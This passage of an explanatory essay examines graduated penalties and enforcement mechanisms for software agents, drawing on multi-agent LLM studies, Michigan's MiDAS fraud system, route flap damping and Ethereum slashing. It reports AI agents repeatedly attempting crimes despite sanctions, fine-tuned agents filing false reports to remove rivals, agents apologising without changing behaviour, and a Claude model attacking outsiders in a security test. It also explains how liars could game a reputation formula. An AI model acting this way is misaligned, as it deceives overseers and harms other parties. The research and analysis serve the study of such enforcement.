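In the towns where software refused every crime, it blocked all 341 attempts across 18 runs. Anchor made 109 of the 124 attempts in the first two studies. The software did not make Anchor stop trying, but it could block each attempt anyway. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed only four of 39 tools, all obviously harmful, and did not measure what honest agents might lose under stricter rules.

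Prevention also depends on who controls the software. In another study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform. When that organisation cheated, the platform let the organisation's agents commit 71 crimes and rejected all 42 complaints about them. A shared record, which the other organisations checked for themselves, prevented every crime despite the same cheating. The agents did not adapt to the dishonest platform. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though none succeeded. By contrast, the workers in Wang and colleagues' simulation filed about half as many lawsuits when a corrupt court usually overturned rulings in their favour.

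*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared prevention with several kinds of penalty in a market. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. The researchers prompted each agent to care only about its own utility. During the 200 rounds, they introduced up to 16 "trolls", simple programs that always cheated. The table gives the honest agents' average utility, summed over the rounds shown.

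| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | All 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed exchange | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Escalating ladder | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
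| Punishment by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Guaranteed exchange did best. If both partners handed a trade to a neutral mediator program, it delivered both sets of goods, so neither could cheat. The service was free, and agents used it for 58% of trades. No agent cheated in the rest, and Ng and Shen suggest that the option of using the mediator discouraged cheating even in direct trades.

The market in which agents could punish each other did worst. An agent could anonymously give up 1 unit of utility to make another lose 3. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to agents leaving punishment to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, this market should have done about as well as one with messages only, and it earned far less even before the first troll arrived. The punishments probably did some of the damage, since the two agents together lost 4 units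 for every 1 given up to punish.

The escalating ladder, adapted from the one in the Cournot experiment, performed better than the other penalties. It began with a warning, continued with fines of 2, 4 and 6 units, and ended with a three-round suspension. Before the trolls arrived, agents under the ladder earned the same as agents with messages only. As the number of trolls grew, they began to earn more than the messages-only agents. Fines can't change a program that always cheats, so the gain probably came from the suspensions, which temporarily kept trolls out of the market.

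Penalties for breaking contracts can discourage useful activity. An agent that signed a contract and broke it automatically paid 6 units, whatever the size of the trade. Signatories still broke 21% of the contracts that came due, though some of these agents may have been trolls. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, down from 12,563 with messages only. Ng and Shen report that agents saw the penalty clause as a risk, and that negotiating a contract took several extra steps. CoopEval, an earlier benchmark of simpler games by Tewolde and colleagues, found both contracts and mediation effective, so the poor result for contracts may be specific to this market.

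Each mechanism ran only once. In later tests of the mediator against different kinds of troll, the total ranged from 1,350 to 1,773, so the ladder's small advantage over messages alone could easily be due to chance. The gap between guaranteed exchange and punishment by other agents is much larger than that range, which is good evidence for preventing violations where a program can check what each side delivers.

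### Prompt, training or operator

By Anagnou and Salge's definition, an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is under threat. The stake may come from the agent's prompt, such as an instruction to maximise its units, or from its training. A penalty can change an agent's behaviour only if it affects something in which the agent has a stake. By this test, Anchor apparently had no stake in Influence.

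The simplest way to give an agent a stake in a sanction is through its prompt. An agent told to maximise credits has a reason to avoid a fine in credits, provided it can see the fine and what caused it. The firms in the Cournot market met both conditions, because their prompts contained an instruction to seek profit and a record of every fine. In the town, a sanction changed Anchor's score but not its profile. Deleting the lines about conflict from the profile might have achieved what 54 sanctions did not, although the researchers did not try it. Normally, only an agent's operator can make such a change, so a platform or another agent can't use it as a penalty.

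Training may give agents some stake in what happens to them. Anagnou and Salge discuss a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025) in which the prompt stated that agents would die if their energy ran out. No instruction told them to value survival, yet many abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal area. With GPT-4o and several other models, only 33% completed the task. A threat of removal might therefore influence an agent that ignores fines. The comparison is loose, though, because these agents were avoiding a physical danger in the simulation, not punishment for breaking a norm.

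Developers can also change a model's behaviour by training it further. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of a 2026 incident in which a Claude model attacked outsiders during a security test. The original model began the attack in 83% of the replays, and newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%. But retraining is a poor way to punish a single violation, because only the developer can do it, it takes time, and it changes the model for every customer, including those whose agents followed the rules.

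Anagnou and Salge point out that language-model agents can also respond to a penalty by apologising and promising to improve while continuing as before. They propose making the sanction harsher to see whether the agent's actions change or only its apologies. A platform that restores an agent's privileges after a convincing apology would not detect whether its behaviour had changed.

An operator, by contrast, can remember penalties, add them up across many agents and compare them with the profit from breaking the rules. The data service would therefore charge fines to the client company's account and send a notice identifying the agent and the violation. But the company may take hours to read the notice, and an agent like Anchor offends again on its next turn, so the service would still have to restrict the agent in the meantime.

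## Detection errors and false accusations

If the data service restricts an agent before its operator has read the notice, a compliant agent mistaken for a violator (a false positive) can lose access too. Requiring several strikes spares most false positives a heavy penalty. But errors also change how large a penalty must be to deter violations, and which agents find the service worth using.

### How errors weaken a penalty

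Becker's condition, that the expected fine pS must exceed the gain g, ignores the fact that compliance can also cost something. If the service flags a compliant agent with probability q, that agent still expects to pay qS, and complying saves it only the difference. A fine therefore deters only if

(p − q)S > g

Ivan Png analysed this effect for court errors in 1986. With p at 0.25 and q at 0.02, the data service needs a fine above 65 credits, instead of 60, to deter an agent that gains 15. The correction is small because q is small; if q were 0.10, the fine would have to exceed 100 credits. If q equalled p, no fine would deter anyone, because agents would expect the same fines whether they complied or violated.

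Missed violations and false flags both weaken deterrence by reducing p − q. False flags also cost compliant agents money. Suppose an agent earns 1 credit per round from permitted use and has nothing to gain from extra requests. If the fine is S credits, false flags cost the agent 0.02 × S per round on average, so it does better to leave once S exceeds 50. If each false flag mistakes ordinary use for major overuse and brings a fine of 160 credits, the agent loses an average of 3.2 credits per round to fines, more than three times what it earns.

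The next table shows the lowest fine that deters a violation that gains 15 credits at different error rates, and what that fine costs a compliant agent.

| Chance of flagging a violation (p) | Chance of a false flag (q) | Fine needed | Cost of false flags per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 65.2 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 100.0 | 10.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 61.2 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 15.3 | 0.31 |

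At the service's current error rates, any fine that deters this violation drives out compliant agents that earn less than 1.30 credits per round. An appeal process that overturned three quarters of the false flags and none of the correct ones would lower that threshold to 0.31. Catching every violation would also lower it to 0.31, because a much smaller fine would then be enough to deter the violation.

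Fines can also drive out compliant agents while violators stay. A second agent might earn 1 credit from permitted use but be able to gain 15 more by exceeding its quota. Violating is profitable for this agent until the fine reaches 64 credits, whereas the agent with no use for extra requests leaves at 50. A fine between those two figures therefore drives out only the compliant agent. Above 64, the second agent leaves too, so no fine makes it comply.

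One remedy is a subsidy, which Png's paper considers alongside the penalty. If the service paid each agent 1.30 credits for every round in which that agent made requests, the payment would cancel the expected cost of false flags without making violations more attractive. The service would have to stop operators from running idle agents just to collect the payment.

Fitting fines to harm can also help, depending on which errors occur. A flat fine of 90 credits costs a compliant agent 1.80 per round. The harm-based fines of 20 and 160 cost it only 0.40 if every false flag is for minor overuse, but 1.80 if half are for major overuse.

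### How much evidence to require

An enforcer can reduce false flags by demanding stronger evidence, but it will then miss more violations. Suppose a stricter test lowered the chance of flagging a violation (p) from 0.25 to 0.15 and the chance of flagging a compliant round (q) from 0.02 to 0.002. If one round in 20 contained a violation, total errors would fall from about 57 to 44 per 1,000 checks. But p − q would also fall, from 0.23 to 0.148, so a fine of the same size would deter less.

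*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard of proof may give people the strongest incentive to behave well. Legal scholars usually assume that this standard minimises court errors, but the paper argues that it does not. The higher standard in civil-law countries may be a compromise between incentives and avoiding errors.

The data service's choice of test depends on whether it can raise its fines. With the stricter test, it would need a fine above 101 credits to deter a gain of 15, but false flags would then cost a compliant agent only 0.20 credits per round. If agents can pay that fine, the stricter test is clearly better. If they hold only 70 credits, the stricter test deters gains of up to about 10 credits, while the lenient test deters gains of up to 16.

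People do not seem to demand better evidence when the penalty is heavier. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a laboratory game in which a third party decided whether to punish a suspected taker. The quality of the evidence affected that decision, but the size of the sanction and the amount of harm did not. Potential takers responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size. An escalating schedule would therefore need an explicit rule requiring stronger proof for later, heavier steps.

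### Experiments with unreliable information

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) reports an experiment on how people punish when they can't be sure who broke the norm. In Bonn, 192 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with an endowment of 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. Each participant then saw a figure for what each of the others had contributed. Depending on the condition, the figure was correct with a probability of 100%, 90% or 50%, and was otherwise a random number. In three of the four conditions, participants received 10 more tokens that they could spend on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from the target. The fourth had 50% accuracy and no punishment.

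| Accuracy | Punishment | Mean contribution | How often people punished | Tokens spent per punishment | Mean earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 2.20 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 2.07 | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 1.84 | 31.2 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | – | 35.3 |

The earnings in the second and fourth rows follow from the payoff formula, with 10 tokens added where there was no punishment to make all rows comparable. At 50% accuracy, people would have been better off without the option to punish. They punished a little more lightly than people with accurate information, but twice as often.

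Doubt also made penalties less proportional. In the study's regressions, penalties increased only about a third as steeply with lower reported contributions at 50% accuracy as at 100%. Each punishment point led people who had contributed less than average to raise their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, and the others to cut theirs by about 0.5. These reactions did not differ systematically with accuracy, so the damage came mainly from punishing more of the wrong people.

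In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) examined whether harsher penalties can make up for errors by varying the severity of punishment and the accuracy of the public record. The 339 participants in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, and in each round a player contributed either all 20 tokens or none. Each contributed token paid half a token to each of the three members, so a player earned 10 more by keeping the tokens than by contributing them. In the conditions with errors, the record showed one contribution in ten as no contribution. It never showed the reverse, so in the notation above p was 1 and q was 0.1.

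Regular punishment took 3 tokens from the target for every token the punisher spent, up to what the target had earned in that round. Strong punishment took 6 and had no such limit.

| Punishment | Contribution, no errors | Contribution, with errors | Earnings, no errors | Earnings, with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
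| Strong | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, harsher punishment raised earnings when the record was accurate. When the record contained errors, earnings were lowest with regular punishment, and about the same with strong punishment as with none. The difference between regular and strong punishment is fairly reliable (p = 0.03). The difference between regular punishment and none is less certain. Ambrus and Greiner call it significant in their abstract, but their direct comparison of groups gave p = 0.32.

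The formula alone predicts a much smaller effect, since a 10% error rate weakens the incentive to contribute by only a tenth. But people who were punished after contributing became less likely to contribute in the next round, and non-contributors responded less to regular punishment when the record was unreliable. A program that calculates expected costs would not react to unfairness this way. A reinforcement learning agent might react similarly, but because each undeserved penalty lowers its estimate of what contributing is worth. Early fines had a similar effect in the penalty game, where they drove learners away from useful actions.

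Letting the group decide on punishment may limit the harm from errors. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) reports an experiment in which democratic punishment led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, with or without errors. The paper attributes this mainly to less punishment of people who had contributed. A vote can also correct errors if the voters have independent information. If three independent observers each have a 10% chance of wrongly seeing a violation, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting can't correct an error in a record that all three rely on.

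### When the accusers are competitors

The errors in these experiments were random. When agents report one another, some of the errors are lies. Ye and Steinhardt gave language-model agents a way to report violations and a reason to misuse it, since an agent that gets a rival removed has one fewer competitor. They built three environments:

- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents write posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
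- In chatbot competition, two agents answer the same request, and the one that more of five simulated users prefer earns a point. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- In fishing, 4 to 20 agents each take up to 100 fish per round from a lake that starts with 3,000. The fishery collapses if fewer than 100 remain. The norms come from a United Nations code of conduct.

Half the agents in every run were "good" and half were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt created four types of bad agent. They fine-tuned one type on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. The other three types received prompts that encouraged them to win at all costs, hinted at misusing reports, or openly instructed them to misuse reports. Each type was tested in all three environments, which gave 12 settings with eight runs each.

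The fine-tuned agents made false reports even though nothing in their training concerned reporting. In marketing and chatbot competition, their reports were false much more often than those of good agents, and only the bad agents reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. In fishing, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this difference is strategic, because removing any rival helps an agent that competes for votes, while an agent that depends on a shared lake gains most from removing those who overfish. The number of competitors made no clear difference to how often agents lied.

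### Five ways to handle a report

The study used removal as the only penalty and compared five mechanisms for deciding when to impose it. Under the Naive mechanism, every report leads to the removal of the reported agent. With fine-tuned bad agents, this removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in marketing and chatbot competition. In fishing, agents given the win-at-all-costs prompt reported so indiscriminately that the system broke down within three rounds.

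Checked adds a verifier, a small language model that reads the target's actions from the three most recent rounds and the reporter's reason. The target is removed only if the verifier finds a clear violation. However, every report requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

Backfire removes the reporter when the verifier rejects its report. This stops persistent liars quickly, but it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistake.

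RepVote instead keeps a reputation for each reporter. With v for the number of its reports that the verifier has confirmed and f for the number it has rejected, the reputation is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier checks the target once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a lower reputation has to report the target again or needs others to report it too. After the check, the reputations of all the reporters change and the suspicion score returns to zero.

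A liar can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. In the long run, its reputation approaches the share of its reports that are true, so an agent that lies in fewer than one report in three can keep a reputation above 2/3. EscRepVote closes this gap in two steps. It first multiplies the weight of a false report by a factor k, and then makes each further false report heavier than the last, so that the first costs k, the second 2k and the third 3k. The total for f false reports is k(1 + 2 + … + f), or kf(f + 1)/2, and the reputation becomes

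ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + kf(f + 1)/2)

Ye and Steinhardt set k to 3. One false report gives an agent with no confirmed reports a reputation of 2/(3 + 3) = 0.33. A second false report adds 6 to the denominator, and a third adds 9.

| False reports | RepVote | Triple weight, no escalation | EscRepVote | Correct reports needed to return to 0.67 under EscRepVote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
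| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 36 |

It takes seven reports from agents with three past false reports each to trigger one check. An agent that files 300 reports can include up to 100 false ones under RepVote and keep its reputation at 2/3 or above throughout. The limit falls to 42 with the triple weight alone and to 9 under EscRepVote.

EscRepVote's escalating sanction applies only to false reports and affects only the reporter's influence. An agent that breaks one of the environment's norms still faces removal the first time the verifier confirms the violation, regardless of the harm done or the agent's past record.

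### What the comparison found

Ye and Steinhardt had a larger model, GPT-5-mini, judge after each run which agents had violated a norm. For each round, they then calculated the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that a mechanism had removed. The resulting score is 1 for a mechanism that removes agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings where it was best | Settings where it was best or second |
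| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 | 11 |

EscRepVote was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire did best in five of the six settings where the prompts encouraged misuse of reports, because the liars filed so many false reports that they soon got themselves removed. But it also had the worst score in the study, 0.72, with fine-tuned agents in chatbot competition (the highest was RepVote's 7.65, in fishing). EscRepVote would be safer for an operator that doesn't know how its agents will behave, though Backfire could be used in a system known to be full of reckless liars.

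Small differences between scores mean little. With k set to 3, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs of one marketing setting and 3.40 over four runs of the same setting in a separate test.

That separate test also gives a rough idea of the effect of escalation alone. With k at 1, a first false report carries the same penalty as under RepVote, and only later ones carry a heavier penalty. This version scored higher than RepVote in six of the nine settings the two tests share, which is weak evidence for escalation, given the variation between runs. The full EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of 12 settings, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test triple weight without escalation, so the heavier weight could account for most of that advantage.

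The study is more about containment than deterrence. Agents saw a list of those removed, but were not told directly whose reports had passed the check. A liar therefore had little chance to learn that false reports were reducing its influence. EscRepVote worked by ignoring liars, whether or not they changed their behaviour.

Over longer periods, the formula would also silence honest reporters, because the penalty for rejected reports grows with the square of their number, while credit for confirmed ones grows only linearly. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation falls from 0.68 after 100 reports to 0.54 after 200 and 0.38 after 400. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much. A permanent platform would need to let old rejections expire or, as in Rubinstein's rule for accidents, allow more errors as the record grows.

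### Michigan's automated fraud penalties

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. In many cases, the program also found claimants guilty and imposed the penalty.

The penalties were already graduated. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 143* (2013), a person who obtained less than $500 through a knowingly false statement could have to repay it plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times for a repeat violation. For $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount even for a first violation. Someone found to have wrongly obtained $1,000 could owe $5,000. That is enough to deter a claimant who cares only about money if the chance of being caught is above 20%.

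Most of the fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives figures for 62,784 cases that people had not appealed.

| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

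The figures in the table together mean that the agency reversed about 70% of these findings. An earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases put the error rate at 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). Errors also occurred in cases with human involvement, though the cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the rest.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The program could detect a discrepancy, but the heavy penalty was meant for deliberate deception. Other errors arose because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged employers' wage reports over a whole quarter, a practice described in its earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter,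 lost the job and then claimed benefits, averaging over 13 weeks made it look as if they had earned $500 every week, even when they were out of work. Among cases with some staff involvement, this practice accounted for 72% of the reversals up to that point.

The reversal rate is not the same as q, because when fraud is rare, most findings can be wrong even if q is low. The review therefore does not show how much the errors weakened deterrence, but it does show that they harmed claimants, whose wages and tax refunds the state seized. A lawyer for the claimants told the Associated Press that many people never saw the agency's questions, which went to online accounts they no longer used. In a Michigan Court of Appeals (2019) opinion, a judge wrote that the agency had "essentially ceded fraud determinations to that system."

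The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

Michigan has since changed both the evidence it requires and the penalties. Under the current *Michigan Employment Security Act*, the agency can't find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An agency employee has to examine the facts and decide whether the violation was intentional, and a finding based on unreported earnings requires weekly wage figures from the employer. The usual penalty now equals the amount obtained, so a wrong finding over $1,000 costs a claimant $2,000 in repayment and penalty instead of $5,000. The lower penalty deters a calculating fraudster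 only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. A repeat violation brings a penalty of 1.5 times the amount, but only if it occurs after the agency has sent proper notice of the first. Several old discrepancies discovered at once therefore no longer count as repeated fraud.

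## Automatic penalties in use on the Internet and in blockchains

Michigan's program penalised people, but software also penalises other organisations' software on a graduated scale. Internet routers have done this since 1995, and the Ethereum blockchain does it to the programs that maintain its ledger. Both systems normally apply penalties without prior human review.

### How routers penalise unstable routes

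The Internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks. A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. Each neighbour adds itself to the path and passes the announcement on, so a distant router may receive several paths to the same destination and use one of them. When a link fails, the routers that relied on it withdraw the path.

A faulty link can make a route disappear and return repeatedly, which engineers call flapping. In the early 1990s, routers throughout the core of the Internet had to process every flap. According to *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006), the load was sometimes high enough to crash them.

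The remedy was route flap damping, which Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, set out as an Internet standard. A router keeps a running total for each route it receives from a neighbour. Every withdrawal adds a fixed penalty, and a change of path counts as a withdrawal too. Between changes, the total decays exponentially. With a half-life of H minutes, a total of P falls after t minutes to

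P · 2^(−t/H)

When a route's total penalty exceeds one threshold, the router suppresses the route, neither using it nor passing it on. It restores the route when the total drops below a second, lower threshold.

By default, routers made by Cisco, a large manufacturer, add 1,000 to a route's penalty when the route is withdrawn and 500 when its path changes. The penalty halves every 15 minutes. The router suppresses the route when the penalty rises above 2,000 and restores it when the penalty falls below 750, or after an hour at most. Suppose a link fails three times, two minutes apart. The penalty is 1,000 after the first withdrawal, 1,912 after the second and 2,743 after the third. The router then suppresses the route for 28 minutes, provided the link stays up.

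The gap between the thresholds lets a restored route fail once without being suppressed again. It returns with a total of 750, and one more failure raises that to 1,750. If suppression had ended at 2,000, the route would have returned after only seven minutes, and the next failure would have suppressed it again.

Decay also leaves some persistent flapping unpunished. If a route fails exactly once every 15 minutes, its total approaches but never exceeds 2,000, so the route can fail 96 times a day without suppression. Villamizar and colleagues therefore advise a half-life much longer than the interval between the flaps that damping is meant to catch.

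Damping is meant to contain faults, though it resembles an escalating sanction in that it comes after the violation and depends on the offender's recent record. A penalty can't repair a faulty cable, and Villamizar and colleagues treat the running total as a forecast of whether the route will fail again. They also suggest suppressing a route sooner if another path to the same destination exists, because suppression then does less damage. Only people can fix the cause, so under the standard, operators should clear a penalty by hand when another operator gives credible assurance that the fault is gone.

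### When one failure looks like several

Mao, Govindan and colleagues found in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002) that damping could suppress a route that had failed only once. Their example has five networks, all linked to one another. Network 1 leads to the destination, and an outside network, X, is linked only to network 5.

When network 1 withdraws its route, network 5 still has older paths on file from networks 2, 3 and 4. All of them run through network 1 and no longer work, but network 5 cannot yet detect this. It announces to X a path through network 2, then two more paths, each longer than the last, and finally withdraws the route. X adds 500 to the route's penalty for each of the three announcements and 1,000 for the withdrawal. The total is just under 2,500, so X suppresses the route for about 26 minutes, even if network 1 repairs the fault much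 sooner.

In simulations of larger groups of this kind, a single withdrawal followed by a new announcement could cut off the destination for an hour, whereas without damping the route came back within 30 seconds. Mao and colleagues also searched a day of real routing messages from January 2002 and found 8,533 sequences of ever-longer paths that could have triggered suppression. Smith and Panigl cite a measurement in which one withdrawal produced 41 messages a few networks away. The networks with the most connections were affected most, because they offered the most alternative paths to try.

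The data service's three-strike rule protects compliant agents only if false flags occur independently. Here, one fault produced four entries in about a minute, so tolerating a few more entries gave little protection. Software agents could have the same problem if they automatically retry a failed request and the service logs each attempt as a new violation. The service could count all flags within a short period as one, but then an agent could exceed its quota many times in a burst and receive only one entry.

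Mao and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish the two patterns. After a failure, a router works through its remaining paths, each less preferred than the last, whereas a flapping route keeps switching between better and worse. Their version adds a penalty only when the direction changes. In simulations, it removed the false suppressions and needed at most eight extra messages to suppress a flapping route. According to Smith and Panigl, neither network operators nor manufacturers had adopted it by 2006.

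### Raising the threshold

In 2006 the routing group at RIPE, a forum of mainly European network operators, recommended that operators stop using damping. Smith and Panigl, writing on the group's behalf, said that "the cure has become worse than the disease". Routers had become much faster, so a flap did far less harm than in the 1990s, but the penalty had not changed.

Seven years later, the group reversed its advice. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) reported that 3% of address blocks caused 36% of routing messages, and that 0.01% caused 10%. A much higher threshold could therefore single out the few blocks that caused the most messages. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) made the new advice an Internet standard, RFC 7196, which recommends a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least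 12,000 for cautious operators.

The table shows results from a week of measurements in 2010. The last column, calculated from Cisco's default settings, shows how close together regular failures must be to trigger suppression.

| Threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Share of all blocks | Reduction in messages | Failures closer together than about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% | 15 minutes |
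| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% | 4 minutes |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% | 2 minutes |

Tripling the threshold spared nine in ten of the blocks that had been suppressed and kept about two fifths of the benefit. This worked because a few routes caused much of the trouble. If violations were spread evenly among many agents, a higher threshold would lose much more of the benefit.

Pelsser and colleagues also suggest a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without applying them, so that an operator can see which routes it would suppress. An operator of software agents could test a penalty schedule in the same way. Pelsser and colleagues left the default threshold unchanged because a new default could disrupt existing networks. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) later found that at least 9% of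 the networks they measured still used damping, most of them with the outdated default settings.

Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't stop deliberate abuse. Pelsser and colleagues note that an attacker can fake flaps to get a victim's route suppressed, much as the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations filed false reports against competitors. Raising the threshold makes the attack only slightly harder.

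### Slashing on Ethereum

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together by adding batches of transactions, called blocks. On Ethereum, anyone who deposits at least 32 ETH, the blockchain's own currency, can run a validator. This is a program that votes on new blocks and sometimes proposes one. A validator that misses votes loses roughly what it would have earned from them. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, three offences lead to the much heavier penalty known as slashing:

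- proposing two different blocks for the same time slot;
- voting for two different candidates for the same block;
- casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one and so contradicts the validator's own account of the ledger's history.

In each case, the validator has signed two conflicting messages, and any computer on the network can check the signatures. A rival can't forge this evidence the way an attacker can fake flaps. The evidence proves that the validator signed both messages but doesn't show why it did.

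A slashed Ethereum validator loses money in three ways. Since the Electra upgrade, it immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or 0.0078 ETH for a balance of 32 ETH, as set out in Ethereum's *Electra* specification. The network then takes about 36 days to remove the validator, which pays for missed votes during that time whatever it does. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts this cost at about 0.05 ETH. On day 18, the validator also pays a correlation penalty, which depends on how many other validators committed an offence around the same time.

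The immediate penalty used to be much larger. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists it as 0.25 ETH at first, then 0.5, then 1, which was 1/32 of a standard balance. Electra allowed one validator to hold up to 2,048 ETH, so a single mistake could have cost 64 ETH at the old rate. For a validator of that size, it now costs 0.5 ETH. In an analysis, mikeneuder argued that the risk of a large penalty should not deter operators from merging their validators, which benefits the network. This is an example of lowering a penalty to avoid overdeterrence.

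### A penalty that depends on other offenders

Let B be the validator's balance, T the total that all active validators have deposited, and S the combined balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing. eth2book.info's *Slashing* gives the correlation penalty as

min(B, 3SB/T)

Suppose validators have deposited 32 million ETH in total and each slashed validator holds 32 ETH. The total loss in the table includes the immediate penalty and Figment's estimate for missed votes.

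| Validators slashed in the period | Share of all deposits | Correlation penalty for each | Total loss for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 ETH | 0.06 ETH |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.10 ETH | 0.15 ETH |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.96 ETH | 1.02 ETH |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.60 ETH | 9.66 ETH |
| 333,334 or more | One third or more | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

The factor of 3 comes from the attack that slashing is meant to deter. A block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Two conflicting blocks can both become final only if at least one third of the deposits vote for both, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. With a factor of 3, every validator that takes part in such an attack loses its whole deposit.

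The penalty rises with the number of offenders, like the graduated fine in Couto, Pacheco and Santos's model. It doesn't depend on the validator's own record, because the first offence already ends in removal. It can still count as proportional, since a contradictory vote does almost no harm unless many validators cast one at once.

Attackers could pay less by spreading their offences over several months, but their contradictory votes would not add up to a third of the deposits at the same time. The 36-day window is therefore harder to exploit than the decay in route flap damping, where each failure of a route burdens other routers even if the failures are spaced out.

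### Shared faults and honest mistakes

Validators can also commit the same offence at the same time because they run the same faulty software. Puffer's *Penalties in Ethereum PoS* warns that a user's own error costs close to the minimum penalty, whereas a bug in a widely used program could cost a validator its full 32 ETH. If a bug made every validator running the same program sign contradictory votes, each would lose 15% of its balance to the correlation penalty if the program had a 5% share, and its entire balance if the share were 40%.

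This gives operators a reason to choose less common software, which makes the network less vulnerable to a single bug. *Anti-Correlation Attestation Penalties*, a draft proposal by dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), would extend the idea to offline validators, penalizing them more when an unusually large share of deposits is offline at once.

A correlation penalty would be riskier for language-model agents because many of them run on the same few models. A flaw in one model could lead thousands of agents from unrelated companies to break a rule on the same day, and they would be punished as if they had colluded. The penalty would be fairer if the companies could choose among comparable models and knew how many other agents ran on each.

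So far, Ethereum has slashed few attackers. Rated counts 573 slashings in 151 events, none involving more than 77 validators. According to eth2book.info, almost all slashings happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines at once, perhaps to keep it online if one failed. The lack of large attacks might mean that the correlation penalty deters them, or that nobody was in a position to try.

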